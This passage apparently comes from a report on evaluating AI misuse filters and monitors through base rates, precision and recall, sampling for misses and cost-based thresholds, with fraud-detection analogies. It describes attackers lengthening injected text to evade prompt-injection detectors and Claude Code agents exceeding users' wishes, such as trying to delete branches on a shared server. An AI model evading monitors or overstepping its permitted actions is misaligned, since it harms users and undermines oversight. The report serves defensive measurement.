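| AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 70B | 0.856 | 84.7% | 22.1% | 7.3% |
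| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.817 | 87.4% | 31.3% | 5.4% |

The word-frequency classifier did so well because each kind of session in the generated data followed its own template. The token "2026", for instance, appeared in 74% of the ordinary harmless training sessions but in under 5% of the attacked ones. On a second benchmark, AgentDojo, the same classifier ranked sessions no better than chance.

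Precision also depends on which harmless cases the detector sees. The logistic regression with tools and behaviour wrongly flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless sessions but 38.7% of hard negatives. If h is the share of hard negatives among harmless cases, the overall false positive rate is:

FPR = h · FPR(hard) + (1 − h) · FPR(ordinary)

In the test, h was 27%. At a 2% attack rate, precision would be 11.7% if none of the benign inputs were hard negatives and 3.9% if all of them were, a threefold difference with the same detector and threshold.

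### When the error rates change

Abbasi and colleagues also found several ways recall and the false positive rate might change outside the test. When they hid all the tool names to simulate tools the detector had never seen, the neural network's false positive rate rose from 4.5% to 73.7%. At that rate, even with perfect recall, its precision would be under 3% if 2% of cases were attacks. Randomly hiding some tool names during training largely prevented the increase.

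Attackers could also reduce recall by lengthening the text that carried the hidden instructions. Adding 1,200 characters cut the recall of the logistic regression with tools and behaviour from 77.1% to 3.3%. The researchers didn't check whether the longer attacks would still have fooled the agent.

None of the detectors trained on AgentDrift ranked AgentDojo sessions better than chance. AlignmentCheck, which was not trained on either benchmark, had an AUROC of about 0.93 on AgentDojo with both Llama and Claude. At a 2% attack rate, its precision there was 9.6% with Llama and 32% with Claude. The Claude figure is about six times the precision on AgentDrift, but it is very uncertain (20% to 59%). Meta had also evaluated AlignmentCheck on AgentDojo, which may have made the result too favourable.

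Abbasi and colleagues chose attack rates of 1% to 10% for illustration, with the lower end set by the size of their test data. They don't claim that 2% of real sessions are hijacked. They make seven recommendations for future evaluations:

- Report AUROC together with calibrated average precision and the precision at a fixed threshold, for stated attack rates and with margins of error.
- Describe the mix of harmless cases behind every precision figure, and give the false positive rate for each kind and the recall for each attack pattern.
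- State what share of the tool calls in the test involve tools seen in training, and include a test with many new tools.
- Set thresholds without using the test data, and report how they perform on each test set.
- Include a simple text classifier to reveal whether wording alone gives the answer away, and alter any cue that attackers control.
- When a detector fails on a new benchmark, check whether one trained on that benchmark succeeds, and state how unsuccessful attacks are labelled.
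- Test ready-made monitors in the same way, including their own yes-or-no decisions at a stated attack rate.

The first two would be the most useful for misuse filters. Operators could combine recall and a false positive rate for each kind of harmless traffic with their own base rate and traffic mix.

*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) similarly compares tools that detect invented citations in scientific papers mainly by recall and false positive rate. It does so because more than half of its test citations are invented, whereas an audit of 4,841 papers accepted at a leading AI conference found invented citations in only 53, or about 1%. The tools' false positive rates ranged from 4% to 70%.

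### PreAct-Bench

*PreAct-Bench* (2026) reports precision at a stated base rate for a different task. A monitor reads the first steps of a plan, each of which looks acceptable, and predicts whether the plan will end in an unethical act, such as rigging PhD admissions. The benchmark pairs ethical and unethical plans, but its creators also calculated precision for a base rate of 8%. The last column extends this to one in 1,000:

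| Model | Unethical plans missed | Precision at 8% | Precision at 1 in 1,000 (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-27B | 13.9% | 34.9% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3-8B-Instruct | 31.8% | 44.5% | 0.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 26.8% | 89.2% | 9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 62.1% | 89.6% | 9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30.8% | 100% | not known |

The researchers call a monitor informative if it misses at most 25% of unethical plans and has a precision of at least 70% at the 8% base rate. None of the models they tested met both conditions. GPT-5.4 raised no false alarms on the ethical plans, so its calculated precision would be 100% at any base rate. But there were at most 1,000 such plans, too few to rule out a false positive rate high enough to matter when harm is rare.

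The 8% is a stand-in for the rate at which models misbehave. It is the rough share of malicious messages in collections of chatbot conversations published in 2023 and 2024, and *PreAct-Bench* acknowledges that the two are not the same.

### What is known about real base rates

Some published figures from AI platforms measure sensitive conversations rather than misuse. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.03% show heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and 0.05% show suicidal thoughts or intent. ChatGPT handled about 18 billion messages a week, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI data shows hundreds of thousands of users display signs of mental health challenges*, so even 0.01% was about 1.8 million a week.

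OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change these estimates significantly. A detector with a false positive rate of 0.01% would flag 0.01% of messages even if none of them showed signs of psychosis. OpenAI says it has to tolerate some false positives to get useful recall, but it doesn't give either error rate.

Anthropic researchers studied 1.5 million Claude conversations for ways an assistant might undermine users' judgement. According to The Biggish's *Anthropic finds AI assistants distort reality in 1-in-1,300 conversations, rates climbing*, the most common severe pattern was reality distortion, in which users come to believe false information. Action distortion, in which users carry out decisions Claude has scripted for them, occurred in about one in 6,000 conversations.

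The security company Knostic found policy violations by users in 0.94% of the conversations it analysed. But people had chosen to share these conversations online, and few would publish a chat in which they asked for help with a crime.

Other figures are counts without the total number of accounts or uploads, so they don't give a base rate. Anthropic (2026) reports banning 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025 for breaking any of its rules, including those on where Claude is available. In the first half of 2026, it sent 15,079 reports to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. Of these, 12,614 came from matching files against known abuse images and 2,018 from a classifier that looks for new ones. Both counts also leave out whatever Anthropic failed to detect.

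### The contractor conversations

In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its biology filters had not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. The Next Web reports that a setting meant only for internal use had turned off blocking and logging of flagged traffic. Roughly 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges.

Claude Sonnet 5's later scan flagged only 62 transcripts that didn't come from Anthropic's own teams or red-teamers, and staff found no clearly concerning misuse in them. The flag rate still limits how common misuse could have been. If all 62 transcripts were misuse and the scan caught 90% of misuse, there would have been about 69 cases, or one for every 1.9 million exchanges. This limit is less certain because staff read only 30 of the 378 red-teaming transcripts, and Anthropic acknowledges that one of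 its vendors could probably have hired a malicious person, for example as a red-teamer. If all 378 were misuse too, the limit would be one case for every 270,000 exchanges.

Both limits would be higher if the scan caught less than 90%. They also divide a number of transcripts by a number of exchanges. If the average transcript contained five exchanges, the higher limit would be one in 54,000 transcripts.

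These contractors don't represent the public. They were paid to do assigned work, and the companies that hired them knew who they were, which probably deterred some misuse. Their conversations were mostly short, while a serious weapons project might need long ones. Red-teamers, who were asked to make harmful requests, were also far more common among them than among ordinary users, so they accounted for a much larger share of the flags.

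Some differences could have made misuse more likely among contractors. Many of the companies that hired them had no screening that could stop people seeking chemical or biological weapons. In a separate incident, a few contractors exploited a flaw to use models outside their assigned work. The rate of misuse among the public could therefore be higher or lower than the rate among contractors.

The table applies the published rates to a filter with 90% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate:

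| What the rate counts | Rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious messages in chat collections, used by PreAct-Bench | 8% | 99% |
| Policy violations in publicly shared chats (Knostic) | 0.94% | 90% |
| Severe reality distortion in Claude conversations | 1 in 1,300 | 41% |
| Suicidal thoughts or intent in ChatGPT messages | 0.05% | 31% |
| Emotional attachment in ChatGPT messages | 0.03% | 21% |
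| Action distortion in Claude conversations | 1 in 6,000 | 13% |
| Psychosis or mania in ChatGPT messages | 0.01% | 8% |
| Biological misuse by contractors, higher limit | 1 in 270,000 | at most 0.3% |

The same filter's flags could thus be almost all right or almost all wrong. The 8% and 0.94% figures cover many kinds of harm, most of them much less serious than weapons, so they are poor guides for a biology filter. The contractor figure covers the relevant kind of harm, but the contractors are not representative of the filter's users.

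### Reading the flags

An operator can measure a filter's precision without guessing the base rate by having staff read a sample of flags and count how many are right. MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for schools, did this for language models that check its products' replies for problems such as unsafe advice or false claims. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse et al., 2026) reports that only 24 of 4,002 flags on an artificial test set were right, a precision of 0.6%.

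The team then counted a reply as a failure only if every run of the same check, up to five, agreed. They also chose the best model for each check and rewrote the criteria so that only clear failures counted. After these changes, 43 of 88 flags (49%) were right. The checks still caught all 570 severe failures in a separate test, but the team had deliberately made those failures unambiguous, so recall on subtler ones is unknown.

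Filtering out false alarms can also remove real ones. Anthropic monitors its own AI agents with a model that flags suspicious actions and a later stage that discards likely false alarms before staff read the rest. According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), the later stage reduced false positives by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also discarded most of the true positives.

Once staff have measured precision, they can rearrange the flag-rate formula to estimate the base rate:

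π = precision · flag rate / recall

If a filter flags 0.05% of cases and 18% of those flags are right, then one case in 10,000 is harmful if recall is 90%, and about one in 3,300 if recall is only 30%. Reviewers can't tell which recall figure is correct by reading the flagged cases, because those don't include the harmful cases the filter missed.

### Why one base rate is not enough

Even an accurate base rate for a whole platform would hide large differences. OpenAI's three estimates come from the same product, but the highest is five times the lowest. The estimates also depend on whether messages or users are counted. Possible signs of psychosis or mania appear in 0.01% of ChatGPT messages but among 0.07% of its weekly users.

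Customers differ too. Suppose that 1% of a platform's traffic comes from accounts with earlier violations, where one case in 1,000 is harmful, and that the rate elsewhere is one in 100,000. With 90% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate, a million cases give:

| Traffic | Cases | Harmful | Caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts with earlier violations | 10,000 | 10 | 9 | 10 | 47% |
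| All other accounts | 990,000 | 9.9 | 8.9 | 990 | 0.9% |
| Whole platform | 1,000,000 | 19.9 | 17.9 | 1,000 | 1.8% |

Half of the harm the filter catches is in 19 of its roughly 1,018 flags, so the overall precision of 1.8% is too low for those 19 and too high for the rest. Reviewers who start with those 19 accounts will find that half of the harm much faster.

Both the base rate and the false positive rate are likely to be different for professional biologists. Many of their harmless requests are hard negatives. For example, making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against. If a filter wrongly flagged 5% of a drug company's requests and one in 100,000 was harmful, only about one flag in 5,600 would be right. Anthropic has a separate programme that gives verified life scientists access to some models with more permissive biology safeguards.

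The mix of misuse also changes over time. Among people Anthropic identified as using AI for cyber operations, the share it rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of its study year to 56% in the second. The base rate for a filter that targets only those higher-risk users could have risen by 70% within a year, even if the total number of attackers had stayed the same.

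## How can misses and rare false alarms be counted?

Reviewers can find a filter's false alarms by reading what it flagged, but its misses are scattered among everything it let through, which may be thousands of times as much traffic. Card issuers get help from their customers in finding misses, but AI companies mostly don't.

### Where fraud labels come from

*Credit Card Fraud Detection*, by Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, describes how a bank learns which payments were fraudulent. Investigators label the few cards they can check, usually within a day. The other labels come from cardholders who dispute payments they didn't make. These may arrive weeks after the payment, because some cardholders read their statements late and the paperwork takes time. If nobody has disputed a payment after a set period, such as a month, the bank counts it as genuine.

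Banks need the disputes to measure recall. If a bank relied only on its investigators, nearly every fraud it knew about would be on a card its detector had flagged, so recall would look close to 100% however much fraud the detector missed.

Training a detector only on alerts also distorts it. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues tested this on more than 75 million online payments, assuming that investigators check 100 cards a day. A model trained only on investigators' labels was good at ranking fraudulent cards in the top 100 but had by far the worst AUROC, because it had seen few ordinary payments. The best practical method was to train one model on investigators' labels and another on the delayed labels, then average their scores.

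The researchers also tried a standard correction for biased samples, which gives more weight to the kinds of cases that the sample under-represents. The correction made the alerts less precise. The payments most likely to be fraudulent are also the most likely to be checked, so it gave the least weight to the most useful examples. The correction did work when they chose payments at random from those above €500, where selection depended on the amount, not suspicion.

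Disputes don't reveal every fraud, and unreported frauds make a detector look worse than it is. If the detector flags one, the bank's records show a false alarm. Suppose there are 1,000 frauds in a million payments, 200 of them never reported, and the detector catches 90% of both kinds while wrongly flagging 100 genuine payments. The records will show 280 false alarms, of which 180 are really unreported frauds. In the experiments in *FPR Estimation for Fraud Detection in the Presence of Class-Conditional Label Noise* (Tittelfitz, 2023), a study done at Amazon, the measured false positive rate was up to 190% too high. An operator who trusts such a figure will set the threshold higher than necessary and let more fraud through.

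AI misuse usually has no equivalent of the disputed payment. A user who gets instructions for a weapon has no reason to complain, and the victim of a phishing email is unlikely to know which chatbot wrote it, if any did. There are exceptions, such as when an agent deletes the wrong files and the user probably notices. But an AI company can't assume a conversation was harmless just because a month has passed without a complaint.

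Some types of fraud have a similar problem. *Corporate Fraud Detection in Rich-yet-Noisy Financial Graph* (2025) calls it "hidden fraud". The labels err mainly by missing fraud, because it is hard to find all violations in time. Social media companies can't rely on complaints either. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how the image-sharing platform Pinterest measures forbidden content. They point out that some users don't report content they were looking for, and found only a weak correlation between confirmed reports and how often users saw violations.

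### No errors in n trials

Without complaints, a company has to look for errors itself, and often it finds none. The rule of three gives the highest error rate that is still plausible in that case. If the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the exact upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval, as *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* shows for medical trials:

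upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. *Missing data as data* credits the rule to Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

Anthropic's nuclear filter, for example, flagged none of the harmless prompts in its test. If there were about 108 of these, its false positive rate could still be as high as 2.8%. Here is what a test without any false alarms can establish, assuming 90% recall and one harmful case in 10,000:

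| Harmless cases, none flagged | Upper limit for the false positive rate | Precision at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 108 | 2.8% | 0.3% |
| 300 | 1% | 0.9% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 8% |
| 6,000 | 0.05% | 15% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 47% |

The row with 300 cases corresponds to the harmless requests in BELLS-O, where Qwen3Guard had a false positive rate of 0.0%. With so few cases, Qwen3Guard's precision at this base rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 100%.

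To support a claimed false positive rate of 0.05%, a company needs to test about 6,000 harmless cases with no false alarms. A filter whose rate is exactly 0.05% would raise three false alarms on average in such a test and pass only 5% of the time. The company therefore needs either a filter that is better than claimed or a larger test. Four false alarms in 20,000 harmless cases would also put the upper confidence limit on the rate just under 0.05%.

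Anthropic counted the flags from its newer Constitutional Classifiers in a month of real traffic. This count puts an upper limit on the false positive rate without anyone having to label thousands of harmless conversations.

The rule of three assumes the trials are independent. A thousand rewordings of one harmless question count for far fewer than a thousand trials, because a filter that handles one correctly will probably handle most of the others correctly too. The rule also assumes the evaluators would have noticed any error. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule for drug trials with more than 30 participants, but advises reviewers to consider how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects.

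### How many misses could there be?

The rule is much less reassuring for misses. Suppose a platform has 10 million conversations and its filter flags 5,000 of them. Staff read all 5,000 and find that 500 are harmful. They then read 10,000 randomly chosen unflagged conversations and find nothing harmful.

The upper limit for the share of harmful conversations among the 9,995,000 unflagged ones is 3 in 10,000, or about 3,000 conversations. The filter may therefore have caught all 500 harmful conversations or only 500 of 3,500, so its recall is somewhere between 14% and 100%.

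If staff had found one harmful conversation, the best estimate would have been about 1,000 misses and a recall of 33%. The 95% interval for recall would still have run from 8% to 95%.

Reading more conversations helps, but slowly. Even if staff never find a miss, they need to read this many unflagged conversations to establish a minimum recall:

| Minimum recall | Most misses allowed | Unflagged conversations to read |
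|---|---|---|
| 14% | 3,000 | 10,000 |
| 50% | 500 | 60,000 |
| 80% | 125 | 240,000 |
| 90% | 56 | 540,000 |

At a minute each, 240,000 conversations would take 4,000 hours, or about two years of full-time work for one person.

Marchant and Rubinstein (2020), in *Needle in a Haystack*, give a general formula for this. If an evaluator labels cases at random, the number needed to estimate recall with a standard error of w is about:

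N = recall · (1 − recall) / (w² · π)

The number of labels needed is inversely proportional to the base rate, π. To estimate a recall of 80% with a standard error of five percentage points, an evaluator needs 64 harmful cases. Finding them takes 128 labels if half of all cases are harmful, but 640,000 if one in 10,000 is.

### Reading the high scores more often

If the filter works reasonably well, most misses will probably have scores just below the threshold. Staff can therefore read a larger share of the conversations in that range and weight each conversation to correct for the uneven sampling. If they read one in 19 conversations from a group, each harmful one they find counts as 19.

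Suppose that the filter in the example really missed 400 harmful conversations, so its true recall is 56%. Of these, 380 are among the 95,000 unflagged conversations with the highest scores. Staff split their 10,000 readings equally between that group and the rest:

| Unflagged conversations | Number | Harmful (unknown to staff) | Read | Weight of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest scores | 95,000 | 380 | 5,000 | 19 |
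| All others | 9,900,000 | 20 | 5,000 | 1,980 |

Staff will typically find about 20 harmful conversations in the first group and none in the second. They will then estimate 20 · 19 = 380 misses and a recall of 57%. Because of chance variation in the first group, the estimate would usually fall between about 48% and 71%. If they had chosen 10,000 conversations purely at random, they would have found no harmful ones two times out of three, and would then have estimated a recall of 100%.

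However, staff have about a 1% chance of coming across one of the 20 harmful conversations in the second group. Finding one would add 1,980 to the estimated number of misses and lower estimated recall from 57% to 17%. Mistakenly labeling a harmless conversation in that group as harmful would have the same effect.

With weighted sampling, finding no misses in 5,000 conversations from the second group still allows nearly 6,000 misses there, so recall could be as low as 7%, compared with 14% under random sampling. Weighted sampling gives a more precise estimate only if low-scoring conversations are almost always harmless. In the first BELLS tests, LLM Guard missed every harmful request encoded in base64, and a filter with such a gap might give those requests very low scores. Choosing conversations by a different model's score would be safer than using the filter's own.

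Pinterest uses weighted sampling every day to estimate what share of views goes to forbidden content. In Dobi and colleagues' system, an item's chance of being selected is proportional to:

views · (risk score + ε)

The small constant ε gives even items with a risk score near zero some chance of selection, and items without a score get a typical score. The team weights each sampled item by the inverse of its chance of selection, so a change in the risk model makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. The team also checks whether a few heavily weighted items dominate the result. If an alert fires, a model labels the same sample again, and experts examine the most influential violations before anyone accepts that the rate has changed.

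Marchant and Rubinstein update the sampling chances after each batch of labels. They compared their method with others on seven datasets, including one of 85,443 card payments with about 580 genuine payments for each fraud. After 2,000 labels, their method had the lowest or joint-lowest error in estimating the F1 score on all but one dataset. They also drew precision-recall curves from 5,000 labels on a dataset of product listings. The curves from random sampling varied so much that the researchers called them "essentially useless", while those from weighted sampling stayed close to the true curve.

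Weighting can also reduce the number of cases needed to count false alarms when the labels are already known. In *AMLworld-Compact*, Nitarach, Ngampornsukswadi and colleagues (2026) wanted to test language models on two datasets of artificial bank transfers, each with more than a million test cases. Money laundering made up 0.12% of the transfers in one dataset and 0.05% in the other. The researchers kept every illicit transfer and the legitimate ones that other models had rated most suspicious, then took a weighted sample of the rest. This left 3,753 and 2,268 transfers.

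When they used the method to evaluate a model that was not used to choose the sample, the typical error in its F1 score was between 0 and 2.6 percentage points, compared with 4.4 to 7.4 for uniform sampling of the legitimate transfers. The 95% intervals were still 27 to 55 points wide on average, because a model might raise false alarms among transfers that the sample barely covered. Recall was exact only because the researchers knew which transfers were illicit.

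### Labels from a stronger model

An operator could avoid sampling by having a stronger model label all 10 million conversations. This is much cheaper than having people read them. Dobi and colleagues report that labelling with a language model cost Pinterest less than a tenth as much as human review. But the labelling model is a classifier too, so a low base rate reduces its precision as well. If the labelling model has recall r and false positive rate f, the share of cases it labels as harmful is:

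measured share = r · π + f · (1 − π)

Dobi and colleagues give an example in which 0.1% of views violate a policy. A false positive rate of 0.1% would then make about half of the reported violations mistakes, so they write their labelling instructions mainly to reduce false positives.

Harm is even rarer among the unflagged conversations in our example. A labelling model with 90% recall and a false positive rate of 0.01% would find 360 of the 400 real misses but also label about 1,000 harmless conversations as harmful. The operator would count 1,360 misses and estimate the filter's recall at 27%, when it is really 56%.

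If the labelling model's error rates are known, the operator can correct for them by solving the formula for π, which gives the Rogan–Gladen correction:

π = (measured share − f) / (r − f)

With the right error rates, this gives 400 misses. But if the operator thinks f is 0.013% when it is 0.01%, the corrected count is about 70 misses, and recall appears to be 88%. To measure f to within 30%, people would have to label about 430,000 harmless conversations, and they could spend that time looking for misses directly.

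A cheaper solution is for staff to read the 1,360 conversations that the model labelled as harmful, discard the 1,000 mistakes and estimate a recall of 500 / 860, or 58%. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026), which studies language models that label online discussions, likewise recommends letting the model choose what people read and basing the final figure on human labels. It found that models tended to report escalation when a comment addressed someone as "you". Measuring agreement with human labels didn't reveal this bias, and correcting for the model's measured error rates didn't remove its effect. The bias appeared on every forum tested but not in conversations with chatbots.

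Staff who read only what the labelling model flags can't find harmful requests that both the filter and the model miss. Suppose that both are poor at recognising harmful requests in rare languages. The filter catches 500 harmful requests and misses 400, and the model finds only 100 of those misses. Staff confirm all 100, and the operator reports a recall of 500 / 600, or 83%, when the true recall is 500 / 900, or 56%. Anthropic's review of the contractor conversations could have this problem too, because staff read only conversations that Claude Sonnet 5 had flagged.

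Tittelfitz proved a related result for fraud. An evaluator can look for unreported frauds in test data by relabelling the apparently genuine payments with the highest scores as fraud. If the scores come from the detector under test and the evaluator relabels just enough payments to match the true fraud rate, the measured false positive rate is never too high and usually too low, and the measured recall tends to be too high. Among comparable methods that make the same number of labelling errors, this one understates the false positive rate most.

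In the earlier example with 200 unreported frauds, the evaluator would relabel the top 200 of the 280 apparent false alarms as fraud. That leaves 80 false alarms when there are really 100, and raises recall from 90% to 92%. Tittelfitz instead trains many weaker models on separate slices of the data and combines their votes, so that the labelling errors depend less on the detector's scores. An AI company could similarly use labelling models from several developers, though these may also miss some of the same cases.

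Random labelling errors also distort metrics more when positives are rare. Kulatilleke and Samarakoon (2022), in *Empirical study of Machine Learning Classifier Evaluation Metrics behavior*, took 10,000 simulated cases with perfect labels, flipped some, and recorded how eight metrics changed. They repeated this with the share of fraud ranging from 50% down to 0.01%. All the metrics worked well when the dataset was nearly balanced, but at 0.1% fraud none could reliably show how much better one detector was than another.

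The F1 score illustrates why. If 1% of labels are wrong at random, a perfect detector scores 99% when half the cases are fraud, about 17% when 0.1% are, and 2% when 0.01% are. In the last case, about 100 legitimate cases are mislabelled as fraud for every real fraud. Kulatilleke and Samarakoon recommend using F1 together with the geometric mean of recall and the true negative rate, but their results don't clearly favour any metric. They also simulated labelling errors instead of measuring real ones, which are more likely to cluster in difficult cases.

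### Fifty-two real cases

Companies can also test a filter on harmful cases they already know about, but they may have very few. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an "auto mode" in which a classifier decides whether the agent may run a command without asking the user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, reports tests on 52 real actions in which the agent went beyond what the user wanted. In one example of this behaviour, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" and it tried to delete branches on a shared server.

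The classifier missed 17% of the 52 actions, or about nine. With so few cases, the 95% interval runs from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic would need roughly 600 such cases to narrow this to three points either way. The table gives intervals for its other tests too, including one from August 2026, calculated as if all cases were independent:

| Test data | Cases | Error rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
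| Real overeager actions | 52 | 17% missed | 9% to 30% |
| Synthetic attempts to leak data | 1,000 | 5.7% missed | 4.4% to 7.3% |
| Real commands from employees' sessions | 10,000 | 0.4% wrongly blocked | 0.3% to 0.5% |
| Dangerous commands planted in a study | 1,053 | 11% missed | 9% to 13% |

The result for synthetic attempts is more precise, but it measures recall on a different kind of action. Anthropic calls the 17% "the honest number". In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. That mistake may be less common when an attempt to leak data is obvious.

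The miss rate in real use may be even higher than 17%. Anthropic collected the 52 actions from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. Like frauds that no cardholder disputes, actions that nobody noticed are missing from the test, and the classifier may be worse at catching them. Anthropic also used this test set to tune the first of the classifier's two stages, which could make the result look slightly better.

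The planted commands come from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, and the classifier blocked 89%. Planting commands avoids the problem of missing labels, because the researchers know which commands are dangerous. But the resulting recall applies only to the types of danger they chose to plant. If the same few commands appeared in many sessions, the true interval is also wider than the one in the table.

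Apollo Research, an AI safety company, separately inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. After Anthropic improved the classifier, the miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic warns readers not to treat the 7% as the miss rate on real traffic.

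## How should a miss be weighed against a false alarm?

An operator who knows a filter's recall and false positive rate at every threshold still has to choose one, and the right choice depends on how bad each kind of error is. Card issuers can state the cost of both errors in euros, while AI companies mostly can't. Even so, any threshold an AI company chooses implies that a miss is as bad as a certain number of false alarms.

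### The break-even probability

Suppose a case has a probability p of being harmful. A miss costs C_FN and a false alarm costs C_FP. Letting the case through then costs p · C_FN on average, and flagging it costs (1 − p) · C_FP. Flagging is cheaper when:

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

This assumes that a flag prevents all of the harm and that correct decisions cost nothing.

If wrongly stopping a payment costs a card issuer €5 and missing a fraud costs €100, the break-even probability of fraud is 5 / 105, or about 4.8%. The issuer should stop a payment with a 10% chance of being fraudulent, because letting it through would cost €10 on average and stopping it would cost €4.50. If a miss does 100,000 times as much harm as a false alarm, as it might when someone asks an AI for help with a weapon, the break-even probability of misuse is 1 / 100,001, or about 0.001%.

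A filter with a precision below 1% can therefore have the right threshold. The filter from the first section, with 90% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate, has a precision of 0.09% when one case in a million is harmful. In ten million cases, it catches nine harmful ones and raises 10,000 false alarms. If a miss is as bad as 100,000 false alarms, catching those nine cases prevents as much harm as 900,000 false alarms would cause, which is 90 times the harm from the false alarms it raises.

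The rule works only if a filter's scores are real probabilities, and they usually aren't. Suppose half the cases in a test set are harmful, and 90% of the cases with a score of 0.9 are harmful. The odds of harm at that score are nine to one in the test set. If one case in 10,000 is harmful in real traffic, the odds at the same score fall to nine to 9,999, or a probability of about 0.09%.

AUROC and AUPRC stay the same however a miss is weighed against a false alarm, but the best threshold can change. Of the three imaginary filters with an AUROC of 0.95 in the second section, the best had 62% recall at a false positive rate of 0.1% and 88% at 10%. With 100 harmful cases in a million, the stricter threshold gives 38 misses and 1,000 false alarms, and the looser one gives 12 misses and about 100,000 false alarms. If a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms, the total harm from errors at the stricter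 threshold is about a twentieth of that at the looser one. If a miss is as bad as 100,000 false alarms, it is almost three times as much.

### Precision is an average

The break-even probability applies to each case separately, while precision is an average over all flags. An operator who compares precision with the break-even probability will often set the threshold too low. In this example, a miss costs 99 times as much as a false alarm, so the break-even probability is 1%:

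| Score band | Cases | Harmful | Probability of harm | Precision if the filter flags down to here | Gain from flagging this band, in false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 100 | 40 | 40% | 40% | 3,900 |
| Second | 1,000 | 30 | 3% | 6.4% | 2,000 |
| Third | 5,000 | 20 | 0.4% | 1.5% | −3,000 |

Flagging all three bands gives a precision of 1.5%, above 1%, and a gain of 2,900, but flagging only the first two gives a gain of 5,900. To check whether a threshold is right, reviewers should therefore read flags that scored just above it rather than a sample of all flags.

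### Why fraud is easier to price

In card fraud, the loss from a miss is roughly the amount of the payment, so the break-even probability of fraud falls as the payment gets larger. If a false alarm costs €5, the break-even probability is 20% for a payment of €20, 0.5% for €1,000 and 0.1% for €5,000.

Dervovic, Amiri and Cashmore (2023), in *Value Detection Rate*, describe how the payments industry uses this. The authors, who work at the bank JP Morgan, score each payment as:

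score = probability of fraud · amount

Each payment's score is its probability of fraud multiplied by its amount, so a €1,000 payment with a 2% chance of being fraudulent scores 20, and a €50 payment with a 30% chance scores 15. The bank inspects a fixed share of payments, starting with the highest scores. The value detection rate is the resulting recall by value, meaning the share of fraudulent money that the inspections catch. When fraud is improbable, this ranking is nearly the same as the cost rule, because (1 − p) is close to 1 and the rule becomes "flag if probability times amount exceeds the cost of a false alarm".

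They tested the score on two public datasets, the Brussels dataset and one from a 2019 competition. On the competition data, ranking by probability times amount captured more fraudulent money than ranking by probability alone, whatever share of payments the bank inspected. On the Brussels data, it captured more over a wide range of shares. This isn't surprising, since the score ranks payments by expected fraudulent money and the test measured how much fraudulent money was captured.

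The payment amount is also an imperfect measure of what a missed fraud costs. Dervovic and colleagues note that thieves may try several small payments on an account before a large one. A detector that ranks by amount will put those small payments near the bottom, although catching one could prevent the large loss that follows.

No comparable figure exists for help with a weapon or a cyberattack. Banks see many thousands of frauds a year and can average the losses. Catastrophic misuse is too rare for that, and most of the loss would fall on people other than the company and its customers. The harm from a miss also depends on what the user could have done without the model. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A model that found the flaw before anyone else would have helped attackers greatly, but the same answer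 would not help them today because every vulnerability scanner detects the flaw.

### Does unlimited harm justify unlimited blocking?

If nobody can say how bad a miss would be, a cautious person can always name a larger figure, and the break-even probability shrinks towards zero. This is already a problem at a cost ratio of 100,000. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, the average request has a 0.01% chance of being harmful, which is ten times the break-even probability, so the company should block every request except those its filter scores as much safer than average.

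The cost of a miss is an expected value, the harm multiplied by the chance that the miss leads to it. If one missed request in a billion led to a catastrophe costing €1 trillion, this would add €1,000 to the cost of each miss. More extreme outcomes add more than less extreme ones only if their probability falls more slowly than their size grows.

False alarms can also do serious harm. Anthropic considers biology and medicine the area where AI could do the most good, and a filter that blocks biologists may delay treatments. If a company counts improbable catastrophes as part of the harm from misses, it should also count the loss of improbable cures as part of the harm from false alarms.

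Companies can also divide harms into tiers, so that the worst case doesn't set the threshold for everything. Anthropic does this for the filters on Claude Fable 5. Its four categories of cybersecurity request are:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block all |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to trustworthy users |
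| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many, but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging, installing patches, studying old flaws | Allow |

Anthropic has also drafted a severity scale for jailbreaks, from 0 to 4, on which each level is several times as serious as the one below. It adds up scores for how much the jailbreak helps an attacker, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily they could discover it. If "several" means five, a level 4 jailbreak is 125 times as serious as a level 1. A company could use the scale to weigh misses against each other, but it would still need to compare at least one level with a false alarm to calculate a threshold.

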